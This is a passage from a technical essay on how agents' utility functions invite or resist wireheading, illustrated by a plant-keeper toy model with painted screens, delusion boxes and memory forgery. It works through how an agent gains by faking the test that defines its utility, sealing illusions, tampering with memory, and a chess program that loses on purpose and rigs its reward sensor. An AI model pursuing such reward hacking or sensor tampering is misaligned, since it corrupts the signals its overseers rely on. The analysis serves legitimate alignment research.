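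$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}[\, r(h) \mid x, \pi \,].$$

Kosoy's essay states in Theorem 1 that every experiment defines a predictive utility of this form, which is continuous and affine (meaning that it respects mixtures). The theorem also includes the converse, that every continuous and affine utility with values between 0 and 1 equals the average payoff of some experiment whose payoffs lie between −2 and 2.

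The converse is more surprising, because a utility may depend on the results of several actions while the agent can take only one at a time. The proof gets round this by choosing at random. Suppose a green left window is worth 0.7 to the keeper and a green right window is worth 0.3, and the keeper may look only once. The keeper can look left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and receive a payoff of 1 for seeing green. The average payoff is

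$$0.7x + 0.3y,$$

which is exactly the keeper's utility. One look can give a misleading answer, but it is right on average.

For longer experiments, the proof repeats this step after each observation. A utility might also depend on the whole infinite future, which an experiment that ends can't fully observe. Because the utility is continuous, the proof can start with a utility that depends only on a fixed number of steps, then add smaller and smaller corrections for later steps. The agent chooses one of these terms at random to measure and scales up the payoff to make up for measuring only one. Every experiment still ends, although some may take very long.

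An agent with a predictive utility of this kind therefore values what some experiment *would* show, and it does not have to run the experiment. The theorem guarantees an estimate of the value only at the moment the experiment begins, and the experiment can destroy what it measures, as opening the shutter destroys the paperclips in the box.

Occasional experiments can be enough for learning. Kosoy imagines a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can see each ball's colour, but doesn't know which metal is heavier until it weighs some. She describes an agent that alternates between working and running the experiment that measures its reward. She proves that its average loss per step, compared with an agent that knew everything from the start, shrinks to zero as the learning agent gives more weight to the distant future. The proof assumes that the agent can see every state's label,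 that no mistake is irreversible and that the experiment doesn't take too long on average. In the example with only one observation, the loss per step approaches ½ instead.

### Observations the agent receives and observations it could have

The two kinds of utility can now be written side by side. Let $u(o_t)$ be the value of the observation the agent receives on day $t$, and let $R(x_t)$ be the average payoff of the chosen experiment if the agent began it on that day. Then an observation-based agent and a predictive agent might maximise

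$$U_{\text{obs}} = \sum_t u(o_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad U_{\text{pred}} = \sum_t R(x_t).$$

An agent that values observations and one that values predictive states can respond differently to unwelcome news. Suppose the keeper suspects that somebody has hung a painting of a healthy plant over the window and that the real plant is dead. If the keeper values only seeing green, lifting the painting risks a day of seeing brown, so the keeper has a reason to leave it alone. If the day's value depends instead on what the keeper *would* see by lifting the painting, a dead plant makes that value low whether or not the keeper looks. The keeper might as well look and then decide whether to replace the plant.

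Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the agent's history and its predictive state. The agent can estimate these rewards only as long as it remembers that history. She is more interested in rewards that depend on the predictive state alone. For any behaviour, it is easy to construct a history-dependent reward that the behaviour maximises, so maximising such a reward is little evidence that an agent has a goal.

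The contrast between received and possible observations disappears when the agent has no choice of actions. Imagine that the keeper is strapped into a chair in front of the window with nothing to operate. Every test is then just a sequence of things the keeper might see, and a predictive state is a probability distribution over future sequences of observations. A predictive utility becomes

$$R(x) = \sum_{o_1, \ldots, o_n} \Pr(o_1, \ldots, o_n \mid x)\, r(o_1, \ldots, o_n)$$

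if it looks $n$ steps ahead. This is the expected value of observations the keeper is actually going to receive. The keeper might still weight the days differently from somebody who adds up green ones, but there is no longer anything the keeper could have seen and didn't. The causal states of Shalizi and Crutchfield are predictive states of this passive kind, so valuing them would amount to valuing future observations. An agent must be able to act before a predictive utility can do anything more.

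### A plant and two painted screens

The following example does not come from any of these works, and its numbers are arbitrary. It compares three keepers who face the same choice. The plant is dead and the window is clear, so the window shows brown. Each keeper can do one of three things:

- Replant, which costs 0.3 and puts a living plant in the room.
- Hang a painted screen over the window, which costs 0.1. It shows a healthy plant, and the keeper can lift it at any time.
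- Fix a painted screen to the window, which costs 0.2. It shows the same picture, but nobody can ever remove it.

Afterwards, the keeper can only look at the window or try to lift whatever covers it, and observes only the colour. A living plant stays alive without care, and a dead one stays dead. To keep the arithmetic simple, each keeper scores the result only once and subtracts the cost.

The observation-based keeper gets 1 for seeing green and does not plan to lift anything. The predictive keeper gets a value equal to the probability of seeing green in the test "lift and look", whether or not anybody carries out the test. If there is no screen or the screen does not move, the keeper sees what the window shows. The hidden-state keeper gets 1 if the plant is alive.

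| Action | Observation-based utility | Predictive utility, "lift and look" | Hidden-state utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replant | 1 − 0.3 = **0.7** | 1 − 0.3 = **0.7** | 1 − 0.3 = **0.7** |
| Hang the liftable screen | 1 − 0.1 = **0.9** | 0 − 0.1 = **−0.1** | 0 − 0.1 = **−0.1** |
| Fit the fixed screen | 1 − 0.2 = **0.8** | 1 − 0.2 = **0.8** | 0 − 0.2 = **−0.2** |

The observation-based keeper hangs the liftable screen because it is the easiest way to see green. The predictive keeper fits the fixed screen, and only the hidden-state keeper replants. How to build an agent with the hidden-state keeper's preferences is a separate problem.

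The predictive keeper rejects the liftable screen because the test would expose it. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is the same type of illusion, because their agent can always go back to the program that leaves observations unchanged. If an agent values what it would see after going back, programming the box to show something pleasant wouldn't raise that value. A predictive utility with a suitable test therefore solves the problem of the simple delusion box.

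The choice of test is essential. A keeper who values the result of "look", without lifting anything, also has a predictive utility, but it gives the same scores as the observation-based one (0.7, 0.9 and 0.8), so this keeper would hang the liftable screen. The scores are also the same if no screen can be lifted, because "lift and look" then shows whatever "look" shows. The predictive keeper in the table does better because a more revealing test both exists and determines what the keeper values.

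However, no choice of test makes a predictive keeper replant. The window shows green whatever the keeper does, both after replanting and after fitting the fixed screen. The two situations therefore belong to the same predictive state, and every predictive utility gives them the same value, $R$. The keeper compares $R - 0.3$ for replanting with $R - 0.2$ for the fixed screen, so the screen is always better by 0.1.

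If the fixed screen carried a penalty of 0.4, the predictive keeper would replant, but only because a real plant would then pass the test with a smaller penalty. The keeper remembers fitting the screen and knows that the plant is dead, but this knowledge makes no difference because it no longer affects any prediction.

A predictive utility thus gives an agent a reason to fake the test that defines that utility. The observation-based keeper gains nothing by paying extra to make the screen permanent, since he only needs the window to look green. The predictive keeper does gain, because he values a permanent screen as much as a living plant and a temporary one not at all. The permanent screen is a *sealed illusion*, meaning that no test still available to the agent would expose it.

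### When a test can tell the difference

One might hope that the trouble comes only from the stipulation that plants never change, because real plants sooner or later give themselves away. Suppose now that a living plant dies with probability 0.1 at each step, and the painting stays green. The keeper values the result of the test "look after ten steps", after lifting any screen that can be lifted. The plant will be alive and the window green with probability

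$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

The fixed screen will show green with probability 1. After costs, replanting scores about 0.05 and the fixed screen still scores 0.8.

The plant and the fixed screen now belong to different predictive states, and the keeper's test can help tell them apart. Somebody who didn't know which was there and saw brown after ten steps could be certain that the plant had been real. But the keeper now prefers the screen by about 0.75, when the difference used to be 0.1. Being able to tell the plant from the picture doesn't make the keeper prefer the plant, and in this case it makes the picture more attractive.

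Since the predictive states differ, there are also predictive utilities that favour the real plant. The keeper could value the probability of seeing green after one step and brown after ten, again lifting any screen that moves. For the plant, this is the chance that it survives the first step and dies by the tenth:

$$0.9 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.55.$$

For either screen it is 0. After costs, replanting scores 0.25 and the screens score −0.1 and −0.2, so the keeper replants. If we multiplied the payoff by about 1.8, the scores would match those of the hidden-state keeper, who still values a newly planted living plant at 1.

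The two keepers can disagree when the choices change. Suppose a fertiliser would reduce the plant's risk of dying from 0.1 to 0.01 per step. The hidden-state keeper would not object to it. For the predictive keeper, the plant's value before scaling would fall from about 0.55 to $0.99 - 0.99^{10} \approx 0.09$. This keeper would refuse the fertiliser even if it were free, because the only sign that the plant is real is that it might die, and the utility function rewards that sign. A better painting could also copy that sign. If the fixed screen turned brown with probability 0.1 at each step and stayed brown, it would give the same predictions as the plant, and every predictive utility would value the two equally.

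## Which tests, observers and times decide whether an illusion is detected

A painting that turns brown as often as real plants die leads the keeper to make the same predictions as a real plant would, but only because the keeper can do nothing except look at the window. A meter in the soil would show that nothing in the pot was taking up water. A neighbour with another window into the room would see the dead plant. The keeper could also have pushed the painting aside before somebody fixed it in place.

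Two situations are therefore indistinguishable only for a particular observer, with particular tests, over a particular stretch of time. If observer $i$ can carry out the tests in a set $Q$, situations $x$ and $y$ are indistinguishable for $n$ steps when

$$p_i(q \mid x) = p_i(q \mid y) \quad \text{for every test } q \in Q \text{ that takes at most } n \text{ steps.}$$

Two situations that look alike under one set of tests can look different when more tests or steps are allowed. A predictive state covers every test still available to one observer, with no limit on the number of steps.

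### Three kinds of illusion

Here, a test *exposes* an illusion if it lets the agent observe what the illusion hides. Lifting a loose screen is one such test. Illusions then fall into three kinds.

| Illusion | Does an open test show what it hides? | Are its predictions the same as reality's? | Can a predictive utility value it differently from reality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open illusion, such as a loose screen | Yes | No | Yes |
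| Endless success, such as a fixed screen that is always green | No | No | Yes, but it may favour the illusion |
| Sealed copy, such as a fixed screen that turns brown as often as plants die | No | Yes | No |

Ring and Orseau's delusion box is also an open illusion.

Endless success is less obvious. The keeper can never get a look at the dead plant, but can still become suspicious. Suppose a living plant dies with probability 0.1 at each step, and the keeper starts out thinking a plant and a permanently green screen equally likely. After $n$ green steps, the probability of the screen is

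$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.9^n},$$

which is 74% after 10 steps, 89% after 20 and 99% after 44. Somebody in Nozick's tank for whom everything always went well could reason in the same way. The random device that Nozick offers in his 1989 version would make the illusion harder to detect by adding some failures.

A predictive utility can rank the plant above the green screen because their predictions differ, but only by rewarding signs of failure, as in the fertiliser example. It cannot rank the plant above a sealed copy, because the copy shows the same signs.

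An illusion can change from open to sealed, or from sealed to open. A screen whose glue takes a day to dry is an open illusion today and a sealed one tomorrow. A soil meter turns a sealed copy into an open illusion, unless somebody also fakes its readings.

### Differences that are rare or expensive to detect

Some illusions are almost sealed. Suppose a screen copies the plant perfectly, except that it has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of tearing. Its predictive state $y$ is a mixture of the plant's state $x$ and the state $z$ of a screen that is going to tear:

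$$y = (1 - \varepsilon)\,x + \varepsilon z.$$

A predictive utility has to respect mixtures, so if its values lie between 0 and 1,

$$R(x) - R(y) = \varepsilon\,[R(x) - R(z)] \le \varepsilon.$$

If the chance of a tear is one in a million, the keeper will give up at most a millionth of the whole range of value to have the real plant instead of the screen. Replanting lowers value by 0.1 more than fitting the screen does, so the keeper fits the screen unless the probability of a tear is above 10%. A keeper who values the living plant itself would lose the plant's full value by fitting the screen, however unlikely a tear is.

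The result can depend on how long the test lasts. If the screen has a 0.1% chance of tearing each day, the chance that it tears is about 1% within ten days and 97% within ten years. A keeper whose utility depends on the next ten days will value the screen and the plant almost equally, while one who looks ten years ahead can value them very differently.

An expensive test makes the keeper less likely to find out whether the plant or the illusion is there. But a predictive utility depends on what the test *would* show, so the expense doesn't bring the values of the two any closer together.

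Suppose the keeper thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has swapped the plant for a plastic one. A real plant is worth 1, a plastic one is worth 0, and replanting costs 0.3. If the keeper does nothing, the expected value is 0.9. If the keeper pays $c$ for a conclusive test and replants when the plant turns out to be plastic, it is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.7 - c = 0.97 - c.$$

The test is worth running only if the loss from running it is less than 0.07. If the loss is greater, even a keeper who cares a great deal about having a real plant will sensibly skip the test and remain unsure.

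### Facts about the past

Predictive states leave out any fact about the past that no longer affects future observations. Suppose a friend gave the keeper a plant, the plant died, and the keeper bought another that would give the same result on every test. The predictive state is the same as if the original had lived. A keeper who wanted to look after the friend's plant can't express this wish with a predictive utility.

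A utility function on the full history can, and it can also handle the fixed screen, because the history includes what the keeper did. Suppose the keeper gets 1 if the window is green and the history has no step where the keeper covered it, and 0 otherwise. After costs, replanting scores 0.7, the loose screen −0.1 and the fixed screen −0.2. The keeper who values the living plant gets the same scores, although this utility function doesn't refer to any hidden state. Similarly, the history of someone who walks into Nozick's tank includes walking in.

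This only helps if the agent's history shows how the illusion began. If somebody else fixes the screen at night, or plugs in Bramble's sleeper, the agent can have the same history as an agent in the real world. The rule also has to cover every way of starting an illusion, because a keeper who is forbidden to cover the window could still paint the dead leaves green.

An agent that forgets its history may no longer be able to estimate Kosoy's history-dependent rewards. This applies to people in the 1989 version of the experience machine, who forget plugging in.

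The keeper's incentives then depend on whether the utility is based on the true history or on the agent's record of it. Suppose taking a pill would make the keeper forget fitting the screen and lower the score by 0.05. If the utility depends on the record, the fixed screen and the pill together score $1 - 0.2 - 0.05 = 0.75$, which beats the 0.7 for replanting, so the keeper has a reason to tamper with memory, just as the observation-based keeper had a reason to tamper with the window. If the utility depends on the true history, the pill adds nothing to the score, but after taking it the keeper can no longer work out how well things have gone.

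Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study agents with unlimited computing power whose environment can rewrite their memories. Such an agent can detect some forgeries, because its memory must be false if it contains an action the agent would not have chosen after the observations recorded before it.

Other forgeries are undetectable. After the agent adds some steps to its memory, the environment can delete half of them, change the last remaining observation, and then repeat the process. The number of alterations keeps growing, but nothing looks wrong to the agent because every action it remembers is one it would have taken.

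A reliable clock would show the agent that steps were missing. But Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could still replace the memories of the reward-seeker and the prediction-seeker any number of times, because their actions can become predictable enough to forge. They think the knowledge-seeker would be fooled only finitely often, since no environment can reliably predict what it will do. They don't claim to have fully proved this, because an environment might be able to build a convincing forgery by altering a genuine memory.

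Agents that lose their memories can also do better by acting at random. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory and rewards only actions that differ from the agent's second action. An agent that always does the same thing in the same memory state never gets a reward. With two possible actions, an agent that tosses a coin gets one about half the time. Similarly, if a keeper forgot every inspection and always inspected the plant in the same way, an illusion would only have to pass that one inspection.

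### Whether history-dependent rewards mean anything

Kosoy objects that history-dependent rewards can make any behaviour optimal. For example, a keeper might open the tap only on days when the neighbour's dog barks. If the keeper gets a reward of 1 at each step as long as every action so far has followed that rule, and 0 for ever after the first exception, then following the rule is the best policy whatever the keeper believes about plants.

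*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves the same result for Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. For any policy in any such process, some reward function makes that policy optimal. In the paper's construction, other policies are also optimal if they avoid every action that the chosen policy never takes. The reward must therefore depend on the actions themselves, as it does in the example of the dog.

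Kosoy's preferred reward functions depend only on the predictive state, so they can't simply reward an agent for following a rule. She claims only that being optimal for one of these functions "seems like a stronger condition".

Her objection is a good reason not to infer a goal from behaviour if any function of the history may count as a goal. It is weaker against a keeper who has decided in advance not to count green windows behind screens, because that keeper's utility function rules out much behaviour, including fitting the fixed screen. As already mentioned, though, the utility function may not cover every trick.

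### After the agent's death

An agent's observations stop when it dies, but people often care about what happens after they die. Kosoy gives the example of a robot bodyguard whose main goal is to keep somebody alive. If assassins shoot at this person, the robot's best option may be to block the bullets, even though this destroys it.

One way to include death in a model of endless observations is to add a special observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies, and never before. All deaths then lead to the same predictive state, so a predictive utility gives them a single value, $d$. Suppose a robot can block bullets fired at its client, but would die doing so. Blocking them would save the client in one situation and would be useless in another. If the robot stands aside in either situation, the client dies and the robot survives, which is worth $b$. The robot compares $d$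 with $b$ in both situations, so it sacrifices itself in both or in neither, regardless of whether this would save the client.

Kosoy considers letting the agent continue as a "ghost" that still observes the world but can't affect it. An agent that learned about a room through a camera might expect the video to continue after its own shutdown, because that is the simplest way to extend the pattern. The robot's predictions would then depend on whether the client survived. Kosoy thinks this solution is too fragile to rely on.

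She also suggests having many dead states with the same observation and different rewards. This allows the robot to care about the client's survival, but the robot cannot learn these rewards from its own observations.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to utility functions on whole histories. Some of the programs that AIXI uses as hypotheses stop producing observations. If one treats this as a chance of death, the utility function must also assign a value to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter consider treating it instead as ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that stopping usually corresponds to death.

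An example of theirs shows how death affects a choice. At each step, the agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1, or a risky action with a reward of 2 that has a 50% chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$. Always playing safe is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2^{-t} = 1,$$

while always taking the risk is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2 \times 2^{-t} \times 2^{-t} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

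This calculation gives the ending no value. If an ending were worth more than 1/3, the risky policy would be better, because it is certain to end the history eventually. If rewards are negative, even an ending worth zero is attractive. Wyeth and Hutter cite an earlier finding by Martin and colleagues that agents with negative rewards become suicidal when death means zero reward forever.

The robot bodyguard could assign a history that ends with its death a value equal to the probability that the client will survive, given everything in that history. It would then block the bullets when this was likely to help. Kosoy shows that every policy has the same expected utility if a reward the agent can't perceive is replaced with its expected value given the history. But the robot needs a world model to calculate the probability of survival, and it can't make observations after its death to correct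 that model, though the client will be able to observe whether the robot succeeded.

### Counting other people's observations

If the client's observations count as well as the robot's, a useful sacrifice and a useless one no longer lead to the same predictive state, because a client who is saved goes on observing after the robot's death. The robot can then have a predictive utility, defined on the observations of both, that favours the useful sacrifice.

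A simulation that fools one person is not equivalent to reality if other people's observations count. The scientists who run Nozick's tank can see the body floating in it. If the person inside can ask them and get an honest answer, asking is one of that person's own tests, so the machine is an open illusion. If the person can't ask, the machine is sealed for them, but the group as a whole can still distinguish it from reality.

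Several observers can also answer questions that none of them could answer alone. In the earlier example with two windows, the keeper could look through only one and so couldn't have a predictive utility that favoured matching colours. If a neighbour looks through the other window at the same time, their combined observations show whether the colours match, so a predictive utility for the pair can reward matching colours.

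Adding observers may remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose a test gives a score of 1 if the keeper and the neighbour both see green after trying to lift any screens. Replanting still scores 0.7. One fixed screen now scores −0.2, because the neighbour sees brown. A fixed screen on each window scores $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, so the keeper replants. But if each fixed screen lowered the score by less than 0.15, the keeper would rather fool the neighbour too. Nozick's machine for a shared illusion goes further, because none of its users has observations from outside it.

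Kosoy speculates that other people may explain how humans can care about a world without themselves in it. In her model, an agent takes advice about dangers that it can't safely learn about from experience, and the rest of humanity could be the adviser. This would explain one person's self-sacrifice, but not all of humanity sacrificing itself, because nobody would be left to give the advice.

### What separate observations have in common

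With many observers and instruments, it may be more natural to value what their observations have in common than to value each observation separately. Wentworth and Lorell define a kind of variable that suits this purpose. Let $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ be separate *observables*, which are parts of the world that somebody could observe. A *latent* $\Lambda$ is a variable that a model uses to explain the observables. $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it satisfies two conditions.

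The condition of *mediation* requires the observables to be independent once the value of $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1, \ldots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(X_j \mid \Lambda).$$

The condition of *redundancy* requires each observable to be enough, by itself, to determine $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_j(X_j) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

These conditions underlie the translation guarantee for Alice and Bob. If they agree on the probabilities of $X_1$ and $X_2$ and both use latents that satisfy mediation, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

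The proof is short. Given Bob's latent, $X_1$ provides no further information about $X_2$, so his latent must contain all the information the two observables share. If Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, she can work it out from either observable, so it is part of this shared information and Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because once its value is known, it provides no further information about $X_2$. He could also use $X_2$. Alice's latent can be a function of both choices only if each observable determines it.

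The guarantee also holds approximately. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two sets of 1,000. The sets are independent given the bias, and they usually have the same majority. Knowing one set leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. By the theorem, knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

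For the keeper, which variable is a natural latent depends on the choice of observables. If the observables are patches of pixels in the window, the natural latent is the picture the window shows, either a healthy plant or a brown one. Each patch has small independent flickers, but any patch is enough to work out which picture is showing, and once the keeper knows the picture, one patch gives no further information about another. The living plant can't be the natural latent if there might be a photograph behind the glass. If a green window is equally likely to come from a plant or a photograph, each green patch leaves a full bit of uncertainty about which it is.

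Now suppose the observables are the firmness of a leaf, the rate at which the soil dries, and a photograph that the neighbour takes through the other window. A screen over the keeper's window affects none of these. All three depend on whether the plant is alive. If the keeper chooses them well, they have little else in common, so the natural latent is approximately whether the plant is alive.

To see how good the approximation might be, suppose the only signs are the leaf and the soil, and each is right 99% of the time about whether the plant is alive. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that the plant is equally likely to be alive or dead. Either sign alone then leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether the plant is alive. By the theorem, any other latent that satisfies mediation leaves at most about 0.16 bits. So a botanist with a completely different model of plants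 would still have a concept from which the keeper could nearly always work out whether the plant was alive.

This doesn't allow the keeper to value something that no observation could reveal. By the redundancy condition, an exact natural latent is a function of each observable, so it can differ between two situations only if all the observables differ. If somebody faked the leaf, the soil and the neighbour's photograph together, the natural latent would describe the forgery. It is still harder to fake than the pixels, because a single screen can't fake all three observables.

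Learning can also change the natural latent. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes two agents with different beliefs about a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output and input are unrelated. Each gives the other's belief a probability of about $2^{-50}$. The first agent's natural latent contains all million bits and the second's contains none, yet about 50 bits of evidence could move one agent to the other's view.

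The keeper could change in a similar way. If a living plant has a 10% chance of dying at each step, each green step provides about 0.15 bits of evidence for a permanently green screen. A keeper who initially gave the screen a probability of $2^{-50}$ would consider a screen and a plant equally likely after about 330 green steps in a row. From then on, the keeper would have good reason to treat the window as evidence about a picture. A reader commenting on the essay questions whether such changes are a fault, since one decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a system.

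### Choosing the observables

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents already agree on how to divide what they observe into separate observables. Their theorem gives no reason to choose leaves over pixels, so a keeper who wants to use it must make that choice on other grounds.

One option is to use whatever the agent's sensors provide. This is convenient for whoever builds the agent, but in the keeper's case it means using the pixels. Another option is to use observables that are hard to fake all at once, such as the leaf, the soil and the neighbour's photograph. This makes illusions harder to create and gives people with different instruments something in common to discuss.

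Adding observables does not always help. If the keeper includes a window with a fixed green screen along with the leaf and the soil, whether the plant is alive no longer satisfies redundancy, because the window gives no information about it. The three observables may then have no natural latent of any interest. The keeper has to leave the window out because it no longer shows the plant.

That reason depends on a world model that includes a plant behind the screen, and on the keeper caring about the plant. Someone who keeps plants only for the view has no reason to prefer the leaf and the soil to the window. The two keepers can agree on the probability of every observation and still choose different observables because they want different things.

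## Utility defined on the hidden state of a world model

A keeper who cares about the plant rather than the window has a hidden-state utility. In the example where three keepers choose between replanting and fitting a screen, one of them has this utility by assumption. Building an agent that has it is harder because, if the agent learns its world model from experience, its designers can't know in advance which part of the model will represent a living plant.

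### Inferring a model and then valuing its states

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its history, then compute utility from the model's hidden states. He took the idea from his own motives. While he was writing, his dogs were out of sight and he couldn't hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and were reasonably happy. He judged their welfare by this belief because he couldn't observe them.

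In the first step, the agent picks the program $q^*$ that best explains its history $h$:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q).$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the observations in $h$, given the agent's actions. The prior $\rho(q)$ is $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves it. In the second step, the agent averages over the sequences of hidden states $z$ that the program might have gone through:

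$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q^*)\,u_{q^*}(h, z).$$

If a living plant is worth 1, a dead one is worth 0 and the history makes it 80% likely that the plant is alive, then $u(h) = 0.8$.

The history includes the agent's actions. A keeper who covers the window and then sees green knows where the green came from, so seeing it doesn't make the keeper more confident that the plant is alive. The utilities of Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker and goal-seeker leave out the agent's actions, so Hibbard's proposal doesn't contradict their results.

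### Three variables and a switch

Hibbard's first example has an environment with three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each of which is either true or false. They change according to the rules

$$s_t = r_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1}, \qquad r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1},$$

where $\oplus$ gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The rule for $s$ holds with probability 0.99 at each step. Otherwise $s$ takes the opposite value.

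The agent normally sees $s$ and $v$ but never $r$. It also has a switch that acts as a small delusion box. While the switch is on, the agent sees two values of its own choosing instead of $s$ and $v$. At every step the agent guesses the value of $r_t$, and its utility is 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise. The agent's actions don't affect $s$, $v$ or $r$.

At first the agent doesn't know these rules, so Hibbard gives it a training period with a different utility function that makes it explore. With the switch off, the two observations mostly follow a seven-step cycle. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they can't produce this cycle on their own. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off, the cycle has usually advanced by the number of steps that passed. The cycle must therefore continue outside the agent while the switch is on, and the shortest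 program that explains this has a third variable. The agent's instructions are to match the environment variable that it doesn't observe, and in the learned model only $r$ fits this description.

From then on, using the switch can only lower the agent's expected utility. Since $r_t = s_{t-1}$, an agent that saw $s$ at the last step already knows $r$ and always guesses right. If it overwrites its observations for one step, it misses one value of $s$ and has to predict it from earlier ones. The prediction is right 99% of the time, so the agent loses 0.01 of expected utility.

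The loss grows if the switch stays on, because a reversal of $s$ that the agent misses also affects later values. Under these rules, the probability of a right guess is

$$\frac{1 + 0.98^m}{2},$$

where $m$ is the number of missed steps at which a reversal would change the present value of $r$. In the long run, this is four steps out of every seven. After 7 missed steps the agent still guesses right 96% of the time. After 70 it is down to 72%, and after 700 it might as well toss a coin.

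In Hibbard's second example, the agent has to predict a variable that its sensor shows directly. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. An agent that observes the variable predicts it correctly three times out of four and has an even chance the fourth time, so its average utility is 0.875. If it covers the sensor with a picture of its own, the average falls to 0.5. Utility can therefore depend on a variable the agent observes directly without rewarding self-delusion, as long as it is defined on the variable itself rather than on the sensor's input.

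Hibbard's argument requires the environment to stay partly random. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned the rules can predict $r$ indefinitely without looking, so the switch doesn't reduce its utility. Faking its observations doesn't increase its utility either, so the agent is indifferent. A tiny side benefit, such as saving the camera's power, would then be enough to make it stop looking, and it would never notice if its model was wrong.

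Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general version of the argument. They split the state of the world into an inner state $\check{s}$, such as the position on a chessboard, and the state of the agent's sensors. If the utility function ignores the sensors, the value of an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = \sum_{\check{s}} B(\check{s} \mid a)\,u(\check{s}),$$

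where $B(\check{s} \mid a)$ is the probability the agent gives to that inner state after the action. The sensors have dropped out of the formula, so tampering with them can't raise the value unless it also changes the inner state.

The condition that the utility ignores the sensors is essential because sensors are part of the world, so "the window looks green from the keeper's chair" is also a fact about hidden states. A keeper who values this fact has a hidden-state utility and will still hang the screen. Everitt and Hutter construct an agent of this kind, whose utility is whatever its reward sensor reports. They also say that a reward-seeker would enter Nozick's experience machine and that an agent with a utility function on states would not. Their own agent is a counterexample to the second claim, which holds only if the utility is about life outside the tank.

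### Finding the variable in the learned model

In the toy example, one short description picked out the right variable. Hibbard notes that designers can write the utility function directly if they know the environment completely, as in chess, but can't define a utility on its states if they know nothing about it. He places the physical world in between. The designers might want John Smith to be healthy, and could supply his name, his address and some photographs. The agent would then look for something in its learned model that fits this description.

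The search can fail because nothing fits the description or because several things do. A photograph of a healthy plant fits a plastic plant, as well as a photograph behind the glass. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the world to write descriptions that work. But the task looks harder given his later argument, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that future systems will learn models more complex than anything in a human mind, and that this will make safeguards difficult to include. That complexity would also make it difficult to check whether the agent had found John Smith.

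John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that human values raise this difficulty because they are a function of *latent variables*, the hidden states in people's world models. Suppose an AI system shows somebody pictures of two possible worlds, one of which has a genocide taking place in a remote country. If the pictures don't show the genocide, the person may rank the two worlds equally, although they would care enormously about the difference. A system that learned only from such rankings would learn to keep genocides out of the pictures.

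Telling the system to improve the actual world instead doesn't help much, because some variables in people's models correspond to nothing in that world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to *believe* they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what anyone should do.

The surveys support the first part of this claim, but they don't show that each person's values refer to definite variables that someone else could find. Wentworth's later work with Lorell on natural latents solves part of the problem by giving conditions under which a variable in one model must have a counterpart in another. It doesn't help with the ghosts, and it can't identify which of the shared variables a person cares about.

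### Judging the future by present values

Even an agent with a well-chosen utility function might consider replacing it with one that is easier to satisfy. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a design that removes this incentive. He objected that a reinforcement learner's goal is to maximise expected reward, which isn't what people want from it. His alternative, the *observation-utility agent*, has a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. It predicts possible futures and judges them all by its current utility function.

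If somebody offers the keeper a drug that makes dead plants seem wonderful, the keeper judges it by how many plants would be alive afterwards, and turns it down. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, similarly explains that he doesn't take up methamphetamine because it would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now.

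In his 2012 paper, Hibbard also proves that an agent of this kind never changes its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement, and that the environment can't read or alter its program. Ring and Orseau's mortal agents don't meet the last condition.

Dewey's design doesn't specify what the utility function counts. A function on histories could count green windows, which would give the agent a strong reason to paint one. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that any function of this type depends only on what the agent can see, not on what is happening outside. That is also true of Hibbard's $u(h)$, since two keepers with the same history get the same score. But such an agent won't necessarily deceive itself, because the history records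 its tampering.

The incentive to cheat can come back if the agent has to learn its utility function. Dewey also considered agents that assign probabilities to many utility functions and update those probabilities from experience. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess program that is uncertain whether it should win. It assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1, while a neutral result is worth 0 either way. The program can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report a reward of 1. If it would treat that report as honest evidence, it would become certain that losing is worth +1, so it expects a value of 1 from this plan and 0 from a neutral result.

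Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to allow only actions after which the rewards the agent expects to see match the rewards its present beliefs about utility imply. The evidence can then still change those beliefs, but the agent can't expect it to push them in a chosen direction. Losing is now worth

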